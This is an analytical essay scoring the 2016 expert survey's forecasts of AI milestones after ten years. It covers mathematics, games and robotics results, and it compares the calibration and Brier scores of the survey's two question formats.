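By 2022 the Putnam forecast was fairly accurate. AI took about three and a half years to reach the milestone, compared with a median forecast of five, a ratio of 0.68. The theorem forecast was still much too late, with a ratio of 0.28 on the lenient reading.

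None of the changes between 2022 and 2023 is large enough to rule out chance, but the lack of movement on theorems is odd. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and the average predicted wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell by about twelve years. Researchers evidently came to expect much faster progress in AI generally, but not in mathematical research. The combined 2023 forecast for theorems was 22 years, or 2045, which is later than the 2022 median of 2037 mainly because it includes the fixed-years answers.

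When Grace and colleagues published these results in October 2025, they wrote that respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem. Respondents were wrong about both the order and the dates. Within about a year, AI had solved a Millennium problem, while no AI-written novel is publicly known to have made the bestseller list.

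### Why the forecasts were so late

Alexander suspected that respondents gave whatever number of years sounded reasonable, which could explain much of the error. By his account, respondents in 2016 put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium ones five to ten, and hard ones about fifty. The theorem forecast fits this pattern. Nearly everyone finds research mathematics hard, while most people can fold laundry, but a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for machines.

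Respondents may also have assumed that AI's existing weaknesses would last. Grace and colleagues note that in April 2024 the *AI Index*, an annual review of the field, still listed competition-level mathematics as an area where AI trailed humans. Three months later, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

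Another likely reason is that a computer can check a formal proof. A model can attempt a problem thousands of times and learn from the attempts that pass, without a person marking them. After training, a laboratory can run thousands of agents and trust any proof that the proof checker Lean accepts. There is no such test for whether a novel is good or a phone call annoys the customer.

Angry Birds gives an exact score after every level, yet AI still hadn't mastered it by 2023, so checkable answers can't be the whole explanation. Mathematics had other advantages. Proofs are text, which language models already handled well, and solving a famous problem brings a company enough prestige to justify spending millions of dollars on one attempt. The 2016 respondents could hardly have foreseen that spending, although the survey asked them to imagine what the richest laboratories could do.

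### What the milestones leave out

Many mathematicians think that solved problems are the wrong measure of progress. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Tao and 24 other Fields medalists accept that AI can now solve major problems. But they argue that companies harm the field by using famous problems as a benchmark, because a solution is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. In an earlier interview quoted by Williams, Tao explained that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect that "a new type of mathematics has to be created" to prove it.

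The Riemann proof, announced two months after the statement, illustrates the problem. It is 17 million lines of Lean code. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true but have not yet learned much about why, though they may still find new ideas in the code.

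This objection hardly affects the arrival dates, because the survey question was about proofs, not understanding. It could affect whether a proof counts as "publishable", since referees normally need a paper they can read, but OpenAI released a written account of its Navier–Stokes proof along with the code. The objection is also a possible reason to judge the 2016 forecast more charitably, because some respondents may have pictured a machine that develops theories and explains them to colleagues, which is harder than the task in the question.

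### The laws of a simulated world

The physics task requires an agent to spend time in a virtual world and then write down the differential equations governing it. In AI Impacts' example, the agent experiments with a ball in a game engine and outputs Newton's laws of motion. Both graders judged the task unmet in 2023, and no known public result since then covers the whole task.

Parts of the physics milestone were achieved by 2009, when researchers showed that a program could recover the laws of motion of swinging pendulums from tracking data by searching for formulas that fitted the measurements. But people had set up the pendulums and chosen what to record, whereas the survey's milestone requires an agent to decide for itself which experiments to run and which quantities matter.

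The questionnaire's example no longer works as a test, because any current language model can recite Newton's laws without experimenting. A fair version would use a world with invented laws, so that the agent could learn them only by experiment. Current models can operate a simulator, write code to analyse the results and fit equations to them, so a well-funded laboratory could probably build an agent that could do this within a year. If so, the task is already feasible in the survey's sense, and the 2016 survey's median prediction of 2026 may be about right or too late.

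## Which game and robot milestones came late or are still open?

The other ten milestones from 2016 concern games and robots. By 5 December 2026, AI had met two of them, one was disputed and seven remained unmet. Six of the ten had median predicted dates before 2025, but AI had met only one of those, the poker milestone.

| Task | 2016 median date | Date met | Arrival ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
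| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | July 2019 | 1.04 | Met |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players at least half the time, from a video of the screen | 2021 | – | At least 2.10 | Not met |
| Play new Angry Birds levels better than the best humans | 2020 | – | At least 2.63 | Not met |
| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games, with no game-specific knowledge | 2026 | March 2020 | 0.38 | Disputed |
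| Outperform novices on half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 2021 | – | At least 2.10 | Not met |
| Defeat the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played | Late 2024 | – | At least 1.24 | Not met |
| Play a random computer game about as well as a novice, after under 10 minutes of play | 2026 | – | At least 1.05 | Not met |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | Late 2021 | – | At least 1.91 | Not met |
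| Assemble any Lego set from its instructions, with non-specialised hardware | 2026 | – | At least 1.05 | Not met |
| Beat the fastest humans over 5 km of city streets, with a two-legged robot | 2026 | April 2026 | 0.99 | Met |

### Poker

The main event of the World Series of Poker is a no-limit Texas hold'em tournament with thousands of entrants. Even the best player is unlikely to win in a given year, so the sensible test is whether a machine plays as well as leading professionals.

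In 2017 two research groups published programs that beat professionals at two-player poker. DeepStack, from the University of Alberta, played about 45,000 hands, and Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four specialists over 120,000. Both programs approximated a strategy that won't lose on average in a two-player game, whatever the opponent does. But most of a tournament takes place at tables of up to nine, and there is no such guarantee with three or more players.

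Pluribus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, beat professionals at six-player tables over 10,000 hands. Its announcement in July 2019 is the best date for the milestone, about a month after the median forecast. But Pluribus did not play under tournament conditions, because every player started each hand with the same number of chips. In a tournament, stacks grow and shrink, and a player who loses everything is out, so it can be right to fold a hand that would be worth playing for cash. Training Pluribus used only about $150 worth of computing, and a well-funded lab could almost certainly have adapted it to tournaments within a year.

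### StarCraft

DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional StarCraft 2 players 5–0 in matches that the company showed in January 2019. By October a later version ranked above 99.8% of players on the game's official ladder.

AlphaStar falls short of the milestone in two ways. First, the game's software gave it a list of the units in view, with each one's type, health and position, instead of the crowded picture that a human player has to interpret. Second, the top 0.2% of the ladder includes most of the world's leading professionals, and AlphaStar had not shown that it could beat the best of them half the time.

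The requirement to play from video was probably the smaller obstacle. Recognising units on a screen is an ordinary image-recognition problem, and DeepMind could have generated as many labelled pictures as it needed from the game. But DeepMind has not shown a version that plays from video, and no other laboratory is known to have.

### Atari games

In March 2020, Agent57, another DeepMind program, beat the "human baseline" on all 57 games in the standard Atari test. That baseline is far below enthusiasts' records. For most of the games, it comes from one professional tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played rounds of at most five minutes.

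This weakness matters less than it seems because the 2016 question was about professional testers, not champions. In a note under a neighbouring question, AI Impacts also cited the DeepMind study that introduced this baseline, so respondents who followed the reference would have had the same comparison in mind.

The requirement to cover "all" Atari games is harder to meet, because companies released hundreds of games for the Atari 2600 console and researchers usually test only 57. The milestone arrived in under 40% of the forecast time if those 57 are enough, but no public result covers every game. A program that learned all 57 with the same settings could probably learn most of the others, but a few very hard games could keep it from mastering them all. Agent57 needed tens of billions of frames to master the slowest of the 57.

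The 20-minute milestone does not allow such long training. The closest results come from a test that researchers adopted in 2019, which lets a program play each of 26 games for about two hours. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero beat the human baseline on more than half of the games.

Two hours is six times the 20-minute limit in the survey question. The 26 games are also an easier sample, since researchers picked ones that existing methods could already learn. But EfficientZero's scores were compared with those of a practised tester, and the milestone requires only better play than a novice's. With differences in both directions and few published scores at 20 minutes, it is hard to say how close current programs are.

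### Go and unfamiliar games

AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go without human examples and beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. By then it had played 4.9 million games against itself, about 100 times as many as AI Impacts estimated Lee had played in his career. Even the 160,000 human games that the original AlphaGo studied before it began playing itself were about three times the limit.

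A program that knows the rules can explore millions of continuations from positions in its permitted games, and it is unclear whether these count toward the limit. Human champions also work through variations in their heads and study other people's games, and the estimate of 50,000 games includes neither. A generous grader might therefore accept a program that used a small number of games very heavily, but no public program is known to have beaten top professionals even under this looser reading.

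The random-game milestone requires a machine to play a randomly chosen game, even a difficult one, about as well as a beginner after less than ten minutes with it. The machine may train on other games. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, can carry out instructions in some games it did not train on. However, following an instruction such as "find wood" is easier than playing well unaided, and the few games tested were not picked at random.

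Speed is another difficulty for large models, which can take several seconds to choose a move while the game continues. The question counts practice in "game time", so a system that paused the game to think might still qualify. Pausing would help in a strategy game, but it would hardly show whether a machine can play a fast game like a human beginner. No known test covers a random selection of games, with or without pausing.

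### Angry Birds and neglected tasks

The researchers' most confident mistake on the 2016 list was Angry Birds, a game that looks easy for a machine because each level takes only a few shots. They gave AI a 90% chance of reaching the milestone by 2022.

AI Impacts pointed respondents to AIBirds, an annual competition in which programs play new Angry Birds levels from screenshots. The organisers have also staged contests between the best programs and conference attendees, and the people still won in the years just after the survey. No known result from the competition up to 2026 shows a program beating the best human players.

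Most of the competition's strong programs came from university groups, such as those in Bamberg and Prague, with a tiny fraction of the resources that DeepMind put into Go and StarCraft. No well-funded laboratory is known to have tried the game, so the task may still be feasible for current AI in the survey's sense.

A serious attempt at Angry Birds would probably have worked. In 2019 OpenAI's program for Dota 2, a far more complicated team game, beat the reigning world champions after playing itself for the equivalent of thousands of years. A laboratory could have built a copy of Angry Birds, generated millions of levels and trained a program in the same way. The main technical worry is that a small error in the copy's physics can change how a tower falls, so a plan that works in the copy may fail in the real game. That seems manageable for a laboratory with a large budget.

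But people can excuse almost any failed forecast by saying that a laboratory could have done the task if it had wanted to, so this claim needs evidence about the particular task. Success at a harder task of the same kind is good evidence for it, and a well-funded attempt that failed would be good evidence against it.

| Open game task | Closest public result | Effort by rich laboratories | Likely reason it is open |
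|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | University programs | None known | Mostly neglect |
| StarCraft from video | AlphaStar, without video | Large until 2019 | DeepMind stopped short |
| Half of Atari in 20 minutes | Human level on easier games in two hours | Some, on the two-hour test | Partly difficulty |
| Go with limited games | Wins after millions of games | Little | Unclear |
| Random new game | Partial skill in a few new games | Substantial | Difficulty, and no agreed test |

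The Dota 2 result is little evidence about the 20-minute and Go milestones, because those milestones rule out the enormous amount of practice that made the result possible. Laboratories also want systems that learn from little experience because real-world data is expensive. Researchers have worked on this for years, and the slow progress suggests that these tasks were harder than the 2016 respondents thought.

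AI labs lost most of their incentive to work on Go once machines had beaten the champions. DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition in 2017, after it defeated Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. Winning again with fewer training games would interest specialists but bring much less publicity.

A forecast for a task that laboratories neglected can still be right, but only if the task was feasible by the forecast date. A laboratory could quite possibly master Angry Birds today, but if it needed methods that did not exist in 2020, the forecast was still too early. The Dota 2 and StarCraft results make it more likely than not that a well-funded laboratory could have mastered the game by about 2020, so the 2016 median forecast may have been right. The same reasoning suggests that StarCraft from video became feasible around 2020 or 2021, but this is less certain because nobody had shown that a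 program could beat the very best players.

Surveying researchers again does not settle whether AI has reached a milestone. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast still gave a future date for a 50% chance of AI reaching the poker milestone, four years after Pluribus had succeeded at poker. If respondents could overlook a well-publicised success, their future date for Angry Birds is weak evidence that the task was not yet feasible.

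Levermore counted only public results, which keeps a grader's opinions out of the score but treats a task that nobody has tried the same as one that people have tried and failed to do. This is much less of a problem for robots, because many well-funded companies are trying to build machines that can run and do household work.

### The 5 km race

Beijing held its first half-marathon for humanoid robots in April 2025. The winning robot took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, slower than many amateurs. A year later, a robot from the phone maker Honor won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, beating the human record of about 57 minutes, according to the Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026).

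Converting these times to a 5 km pace allows comparison with the men's road record of 12:49 (World Athletics, *Ratified*, 2022).

| Robot race | Winning or fastest time | Equivalent 5 km time |
|---|---|---|
| Half-marathon, April 2025 | 2:40:42 | 38:05 |
| 1,500 m, 2025 | 6:34.40 | 21:55 |
| Half-marathon, April 2026, autonomous winner | 50:26 | 11:57 |
| Half-marathon, April 2026, remote-controlled robot | 48:19 | 11:27 |
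| 1,500 m, August 2026 | 2:21.64 | 7:52 |

The winning robot in April 2026 therefore ran at a pace that would beat the 5 km record by 52 seconds, and kept it up for more than four times that distance. The course was also a reasonable test of city running. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) describes a route through the E-Town district with slopes, curves, narrow sections and more than ten types of terrain.

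Nobody has staged the exact race in the question, but the differences between that race and the one in Beijing cast little doubt on the verdict. The world's fastest runners were not in Beijing. The robots set off 30 seconds apart, each followed by a judge in a golf cart, and could have their batteries changed on the way. However, a 5 km race would put less strain on the battery, and a robot with a lead of almost a minute could start slowly and still win.

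Remote control is not a problem either, because the question does not explicitly require autonomy. The fastest robot, which finished in 48:19, had a human operator, but the organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2. This raised its time to about 58 minutes and gave first place to the autonomous robot.

The robots' reliability was less impressive, since one fell at the start and another hit a barrier. But the milestone is about the best system's performance, and two other autonomous Honor robots finished in about 51 and 53 minutes, both also faster than the 5 km record pace.

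The arrival ratio is 0.99, meaning the milestone arrived almost exactly when the researchers forecast. A year earlier the forecast had looked far too optimistic, because the best robot in the half-marathon took about three times as long as the best human. The August result, from the Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026), is weaker evidence for the milestone because the race was indoors, but it shows that the robots kept getting faster after April.

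In August a humanoid ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record, but roboticists considered sprinting the easy part, according to *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (Popa, 2026). *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robots in factories, in homes and on the move, shows a similar contrast between moving around and handling objects. A 10 cm error usually causes no harm when a robot is crossing a room, but it will make the robot miss a glass it is reaching for.

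### Folding laundry

Clothes are difficult to handle because they change shape and one part can cover another. The researchers still expected a robot to handle them as well as a shop employee by late 2021, and were 90% sure it would happen by 2026.

A year after the median date, the fastest known system was SpeedFolding, a two-armed robot from researchers in California and Germany. MPR News (2022) reported that it could fold 30 to 40 crumpled garments an hour, compared with three to six for earlier robots, and succeeded in 93% of attempts.

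Since then the largest gains have been in reliability and in coping with new surroundings. In *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), the start-up Sunday describes tests in which its robot, Memo, tried to fold 785 garments in rooms it had not seen before. The garments were T-shirts, polo shirts, blouses, trousers, shorts and other types, in sizes from XXS to 8XL. Memo succeeded with 99.1% of them, and its lowest success rate for any type was 94.7%, for blouses.

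Memo's median time was 2 minutes 13 seconds per garment, or about 27 garments an hour, which was slower than SpeedFolding four years earlier. The comparison slightly disadvantages Memo because its time included fetching each garment from a bed, a basket or the floor and recovering from mistakes. Even so, shorts took a median of 74 seconds and thin long-sleeved tops 164 seconds, which would be very slow for a shop worker.

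Sunday left out socks, bras and underwear, but this hardly affects the milestone because shop employees spend most of their folding time on shirts, jumpers and trousers. The quality standard matters more. Sunday gave 98.3% of the finished folds four or five stars out of five, but a fold could get five stars with its edges almost two inches out of line, and a shop would probably want clothes on display to be folded more neatly than that.

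Memo also did well outside the company's own tests, folding 1,860 garments in 20 families' homes over several weeks in autumn 2026. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reports that it worked without remote control for 99.8% of the task time and had no hardware faults. Sunday supplied these figures, but they suggest that careful preparation doesn't fully explain the July results.

Other companies have focused on speed. XYZ cut its robot's time per garment from about 50 seconds to about 25, with a success rate of 96%, according to Financial News' *Optimizing a Chinese Robot with AI Cuts Clothing-Folding Time by 25 Seconds* (2026). Small teams are further behind. *Learning to Fold*, which describes one entry in a 2026 garment-folding contest, reports a 79.6% success rate for the program that placed first of 62 in the online round.

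It is hard to say whether 25 seconds is fast enough, because nobody seems to have timed the typical shop employee. MPR News quotes a dry cleaner's estimate of 20 minutes for an average load, which is 40 seconds per garment if the load has 30 garments. Someone who folds clothes for a living is presumably quicker.

Published comparisons with human speed may also overstate how fast robots are. Rivière and Denain report that a robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, at roughly 60% of human speed. That is about one napkin every 100 seconds, which implies that a person would take about a minute. Unless the fold was elaborate, that is very slow for a person. They estimate that robots from two other companies, Physical Intelligence and Figure, took about five times as long as a person would, even with simple items.

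Towels are easier to fold than clothes because they are all much the same shape. DYNA's robots folded more than 200,000 of them for commercial clients in three months. Nikitas (2026) reported in *Γαλλικό ρομπότ διπλώνει πετσέτες 18 ώρες χωρίς ανθρώπινη βοήθεια* that the French company Gobano announced a 99.5% success rate in an industrial laundry in December 2026. DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, still called folding a single towel one of the trickiest tasks for robots. Success with towels shows that a robot can work through a long shift, but not that it can fold all the kinds of clothes a shop sells.

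The laundry milestone therefore remains unmet. XYZ's robot may be about as fast as a shop employee, but it fails one time in 25. Memo rarely fails but takes about five times as long. No publicly known robot is both as fast as XYZ's and as reliable as Memo. A well-funded lab might be able to build one within a year, so the task may already be feasible. Even then, the forecast would have been several years too early. Companies have been working hard on this problem, so lack of interest can't explain the delay.

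### Assembling Lego

The Lego milestone requires a robot to assemble "any" set, given the pieces and the instructions. Some sets contain thousands of pieces, including gears, axles, flexible tubes and stickers. The robot has to find the right piece in a pile, work out from a drawing where it goes and press it into place without breaking what it has already built.

Small error rates add up over such a long task. If a robot placed each piece correctly 99.9% of the time and could not repair mistakes, its chance of finishing a 1,000-piece set would be

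0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

If a robot placed each piece correctly 99% of the time, its chance of placing them all correctly would be about 1 in 23,000. It therefore needs to detect and correct its own errors, as Memo does when it drops a shirt. This is harder with Lego, because a misplaced brick may not cause trouble until many steps later, when the robot has to take part of the model apart.

Public demonstrations cover only parts of the task. In 2025 the company Generalist showed a robot with ordinary grippers copying a small Lego structure that a person had just built. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon have used robot arms to build larger designs, but with a tool made specially for gripping bricks, which the milestone's hardware condition seems to exclude. Neither system followed the printed instructions for a shop-bought set.

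Furniture assembly, which also involves following a plan and fitting parts together, was at an early stage when Rivière and Denain reviewed it in February 2026. The best example they found was a Berkeley robot that held planks in place while a person put in all the screws. It could handle only one type of plank, and the last plank needed special handles. Robots did better at single precise movements, such as turning a key or putting earphones in their case, but they were usually three to five times slower than people and had rarely shown that they could handle unfamiliar objects. Wiring a house, which AI Impacts added to the survey in 2023, requires many of the same skills.

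The Lego milestone is more likely still open because the task is difficult than because it has been neglected. The underlying skills would be worth a great deal in factories, and companies trying hard to develop them have not yet got them to work reliably on varied parts. Neglect may explain part of the delay, since a robot that builds Lego would have few buyers. The milestone is only slightly overdue by the median forecast, and the researchers put the chance of success at 90% only by 2031.

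## What does the 2016 survey's record show after ten years?

By the summer of 2026, ten years after the 2016 survey, machines had reached roughly as many of the 32 milestones as the researchers had expected, but often different ones. Respondents who gave dates scored about as badly as they would have by guessing at random. Those who gave probabilities did better, but at best about as well as someone who answered 50% to every question.

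Both question formats can be scored for the first time at ten years. Levermore left out the fixed-years answers in 2023 because none of their dates had come. The fixed-probabilities answers are now also a harder test. At 5.5 years, Levermore's method gave 24 of the 32 milestones a probability of 10%, so the researchers scored well mostly by expecting few milestones to be reached. At ten years, it gives only four a probability that low.

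### The count

| Verdict | Number | Milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Met | 11 | History essay, factoid questions, open-ended questions, questions with no definite answer, translation, grouping images, video from a new angle, transcription, Putnam, poker, 5 km race |
| Disputed | 7 | Explaining moves, Python, sorting, reading aloud, Top 40 song, publishable theorems, all Atari games |
| Not met | 14 | Phone banking, speech from subtitled films, Rosetta stone translation, recognition from one image, imitating an artist, bestseller, laws of a virtual world, StarCraft, Angry Birds, Atari in 20 minutes, Go with limited games, random computer game, laundry, Lego |

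Between 11 and 18 milestones have therefore arrived, depending on how many of the disputed ones are counted. The fixed-probabilities answers imply an expected total of 18, and the fixed-years answers imply 12.9. Both are within that range, so neither is clearly wrong.

The Top 40 song and the theorems have arrival dates a few months after the ten-year mark, but they can still count under the one-year allowance for building time that Levermore also made in 2023. That allowance runs until the summer of 2027, so one or two more milestones may still be added to the list.

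### Scoring the dates

Levermore's rounding rule again sorts the milestones into three groups. Only the Putnam competition has still not reached its 10% date.

| Probability counted | Milestones | Met | Disputed | Not met | Share that arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 33–44% |
| 50% | 19 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 37–63% |
| 10% | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 25–50% |

The researchers were well calibrated on the 19 milestones in the middle row. Their forecasts implied that nine or ten would arrive, and between seven and twelve did. They were overconfident about the nine milestones in the top row. They were 90% sure of these, so about eight should have arrived, but only three clearly did: poker, grouping images and factoid questions. Sorting is disputed, and phone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, Atari in 20 minutes and laundry did not arrive.

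If nine independent events each had a 90% chance of happening, the chance that four or fewer would happen is less than one in a thousand. These milestones aren't fully independent, so the real chance is higher, but bad luck is still an unlikely explanation. In 2023 Alexander could find only one 90% forecast that had failed, Angry Birds. Six more of the 90% dates fell in 2026, and machines missed four or five of them.

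The Brier score comes out the same whether the disputed milestones count as met or not:

| Probability counted | Squared gaps, disputed as not met | Squared gaps, disputed as met |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81 = 4.89 | 4 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81 = 4.09 |
| 50% | 19 × 0.25 = 4.75 | 19 × 0.25 = 4.75 |
| 10% | 1 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.84 | 2 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.01 = 1.64 |
| Total | 10.48 | 10.48 |
| Score (total divided by 32) | 0.328 | 0.328 |

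The match is a coincidence. Five of the seven disputed milestones have a forecast probability of 50%, so each adds 0.25 whether or not it is counted as met. The other two offset each other, because counting sorting as met improves the researchers' score by as much as counting the theorems as met worsens it. A grader would get 0.30 by accepting only sorting and 0.35 by accepting only the theorems.

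Rounding does not explain the result this time, because for 24 of the 32 milestones one of the three median answers was exactly ten years and needed no rounding. Drawing straight lines between the dates for the other eight gives 0.325.

The score has worsened from 0.21 in 2023 to 0.33, which is no better than random guessing. The four milestones that Levermore counted as met among these nine in 2023 are the same four that are met or disputed now. The score is worse because six of the nine 90% dates have come due, and a missed milestone raises the score more when its forecast probability is high.

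### Scoring the probabilities

The fixed-years group gave each milestone a probability of being feasible within ten years, so its answers need no rounding or interpolation. Its median answers averaged 40%, compared with 56% for the other group. Its highest medians were also much less extreme, with only Angry Birds getting 90%.

| Median chance within ten years | Milestones | Average chance | Met | Disputed | Not met | Share that arrived |
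|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30% | 13 | 20% | 3 | 3 | 7 | 23–46% |
| 40–50% | 12 | 48% | 6 | 4 | 2 | 50–83% |
| 55–90% | 7 | 67% | 2 | 0 | 5 | 29% |

These forecasts were reasonable up to 50%, though a little low. Above 50% they were overconfident, in much the same way as the dates. AI reached the transcription and poker milestones, but not those for StarCraft, Angry Birds, laundry, Lego or imitating an artist. Lego and imitating an artist were not among the nine milestones that the other group was 90% sure of, so the two groups were overconfident about partly different milestones.

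The next table compares both formats with some simple alternatives. The "shuffled" rows show the average score when the same probabilities are randomly assigned to the milestones. The table also includes the average of the two formats because Grace and colleagues weighted them equally.

| Forecast | Disputed as not met | Disputed as met |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probabilities | 0.328 | 0.328 |
| Fixed-probabilities, shuffled | 0.335 | 0.307 |
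| Fixed-years | 0.246 | 0.300 |
| Fixed-years, shuffled | 0.272 | 0.314 |
| Average of the two formats | 0.272 | 0.299 |
| 50% for every milestone | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Base rate, known in hindsight | 0.226 | 0.246 |

The fixed-years answers scored better, however the seven disputed milestones are judged. The nine milestones that the fixed-probabilities group was 90% sure of account for all of the gap if the disputed milestones count as met, and about four-fifths of it if they don't. The fixed-years group gave those nine an average chance of 57%.

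The fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers both score worse than a forecast that gives every milestone the base rate, which is 34% on the strict count and 56% on the generous one. The fixed-years answers score 9% worse on the strict count and 22% worse on the generous one, and the fixed-probabilities answers score 45% and 33% worse.

Forecasters could not have known the total in advance, so answering 50% for every milestone is a fairer comparison. This requires no knowledge of AI, yet it scores much better than the fixed-probabilities answers. The fixed-years answers score 0.004 better than the 50% answers on the strict count and worse on the generous count.

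The shuffles test whether the researchers knew which milestones would come first. The fixed-years group did slightly better than its shuffled answers, which suggests a little knowledge, though on the strict count about one random shuffle in four would do at least as well. The fixed-probabilities group showed no sign of such knowledge. If the disputed milestones count as met, its forecasts would have scored better, on average, with the milestones' names shuffled.

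The published forecast, which combines the two groups, looks slightly more accurate. It put 20 milestones within ten years, and between 8 and 12 of them arrived. Of the 12 it put further away, between 3 and 6 arrived. The nearer milestones thus arrived somewhat more often, but with numbers this small the difference could easily be chance.

### Milestones that nobody has tested

All these scores are based on public results, but the survey's questions were about what a rich laboratory could do. Four of the 14 unmet milestones were probably feasible by mid-2026, though nobody has demonstrated them: phone banking, Angry Birds, StarCraft from video, and working out the laws of a simulated world. Counting them as met raises the total to between 15 and 22 and changes the comparison between the formats.

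| Forecast, with those four counted as arrivals | Disputed as not met | Disputed as met |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probabilities | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| Fixed-years | 0.233 | 0.288 |
| Base rate, known in hindsight | 0.249 | 0.215 |

The fixed-probabilities group gains a lot, because it was 90% sure of three of the four. On the generous count, it overtakes the fixed-years group. So although the fixed-years format did better against the public record, that is not strong evidence that it is the better way to ask the question.

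Grace and colleagues took the fixed-probabilities format from earlier surveys about human-level AI and the fixed-years format from psychological research on forecasting. After ten years, the fixed-years format has scored only slightly better, perhaps only because its answers were more cautious. Caution does little harm to a score when a third to a half of the events happen, but cautious answers might have scored badly if nearly all of them had happened.

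The conclusion about skill is more robust, because even when the four extra milestones are counted as feasible, only one of the four scores beats the base rate, and only by 0.016. Counting them this way also depends on a grader's opinion of what laboratories could have done.

### Errors by domain

The expected numbers below are the sums of the ten-year probabilities in each domain.

| Domain | Milestones | Expected (fixed-probabilities) | Expected (fixed-years) | Arrived |
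|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, knowledge and code | 11 | 6.3 | 4.4 | 5–8 |
| Images, speech, music and fiction | 8 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 3–5 |
| Mathematics and physics | 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1–2 |
| Games | 7 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 1–2 |
| Robots | 3 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1 |

The fixed-probabilities group overestimated progress most clearly in games, where it expected about five of the seven milestones to be met and only poker was, plus Atari on a lenient reading. In language, images and sound, both groups predicted close to the right number. Both underestimated progress in mathematics, giving neither the Putnam competition nor the theorems more than a 10% chance. Because mathematics and robotics had only three milestones each, the counts alone are weak evidence, and the conclusion about mathematics depends on how large the misses were.

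In 2023 Levermore concluded that text and code had progressed faster than the researchers predicted, and games and robotics more slowly. The conclusion about games is still correct. The conclusion about text now seems to reflect when the assessment was made, because several language milestones were met close together in 2022 and 2023 and few have been met since. Results in robotics are mixed, since the race milestone was met almost exactly on time but the laundry milestone is years overdue.

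On the 25 milestones that aren't games, the fixed-probabilities answers score 0.29, still worse than assigning 50% to every milestone.

Arrival ratios show whether milestones arrived earlier or later than predicted. An unmet milestone counts as overdue if its median predicted date has passed and undecided otherwise. The ranges again cover counting the disputed milestones as met and as unmet. If the sorting milestone counts as met, its date is 2020.

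| Domain | Early (ratio below 1) | Late or overdue (ratio above 1) | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, knowledge and code | 3–6 | 4–7 | 1 |
| Images, speech, music and fiction | 2–3 | 4–5 | 1 |
| Mathematics and physics | 1–2 | 1 | 0–1 |
| Games | 0–1 | 6–7 | 0 |
| Robots | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 7–13 | 17–22 | 2–3 |

The race counts as early, and poker and the Top 40 song count as late, but all by 4% or less, so the larger misses are more informative. Relative to their forecasts, the Putnam competition and, on a lenient reading, the theorems arrived earliest, while Angry Birds is the most overdue.

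### Near dates and far dates

The median dates of 28 milestones have now passed. If the medians were accurate, about 14 of the 28 should have arrived in time. Between 6 and 11 did, depending on how strictly the milestones are read. With accurate medians, 11 would be unremarkable, but 6 or fewer would happen only about once in 500 tries if the milestones were independent. The fixed-probabilities medians were therefore somewhat too early overall, or much too early if the strict readings are right.

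The delay is concentrated in the milestones that researchers thought were close.

| Median forecast in 2016 | Milestones | Arrived by the median date | Arrived by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 8.5 years | 13 | 1–2 | 5–6 |
| 10 years | 15 | 5–9 | 5–10 |
| 20 years or more | 4 | 1–2 | 1–2 |

Of the milestones with a median forecast of less than ten years, only the history essay, and sorting if it counts, arrived before the median date. Those with a median of exactly ten years arrived about as often as the forecasts implied. By December 2026, a milestone that researchers had put ten years away was at least roughly as likely to have arrived as one they had put five years away. Games do not fully explain the poor record of the shorter forecasts, because only the essay and perhaps sorting arrived in time among the eight of these milestones that are not games.

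Part of this pattern may come from small samples. Only 24 people gave dates or probabilities for StarCraft, 30 for laundry and 31 for phone banking, split between the two formats. With so few answers behind each median, some milestones will get early dates because they happened to draw optimistic respondents, and those will tend to arrive later than predicted. The fixed-years group provides a check because it consisted of different people. They also thought the nine milestones in the 90% group were likelier than the rest, giving them an average chance of 57%, compared with 39% for the 19 in the middle group. So the researchers broadly agreed that these tasks were closer. But only three or four of the nine arrived, so even 57% was too high.

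Whether a milestone requires learning from very little data may explain the results better than its domain does. Five milestones require a machine to learn something new this way: Go from as many games as a human plays, Atari games in 20 minutes, a random game in ten minutes, an object from one picture, and a language from one bilingual document. Machines have reached none of the five. The fixed-probabilities group expected them to reach two or three within ten years, and the fixed-years group expected about one. Most of the decade's big successes, from ChatGPT to AxiomProver, came from systems trained on enormous amounts of data.

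Such a pattern is easy to find after the fact, and nobody has properly tested several of the five. But the fixed-years group seems to have anticipated part of it. They gave Go with limited games only a 10% chance, although AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol less than two months before the survey opened.

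## How did the surveys of 2019, 2022 and 2023 do?

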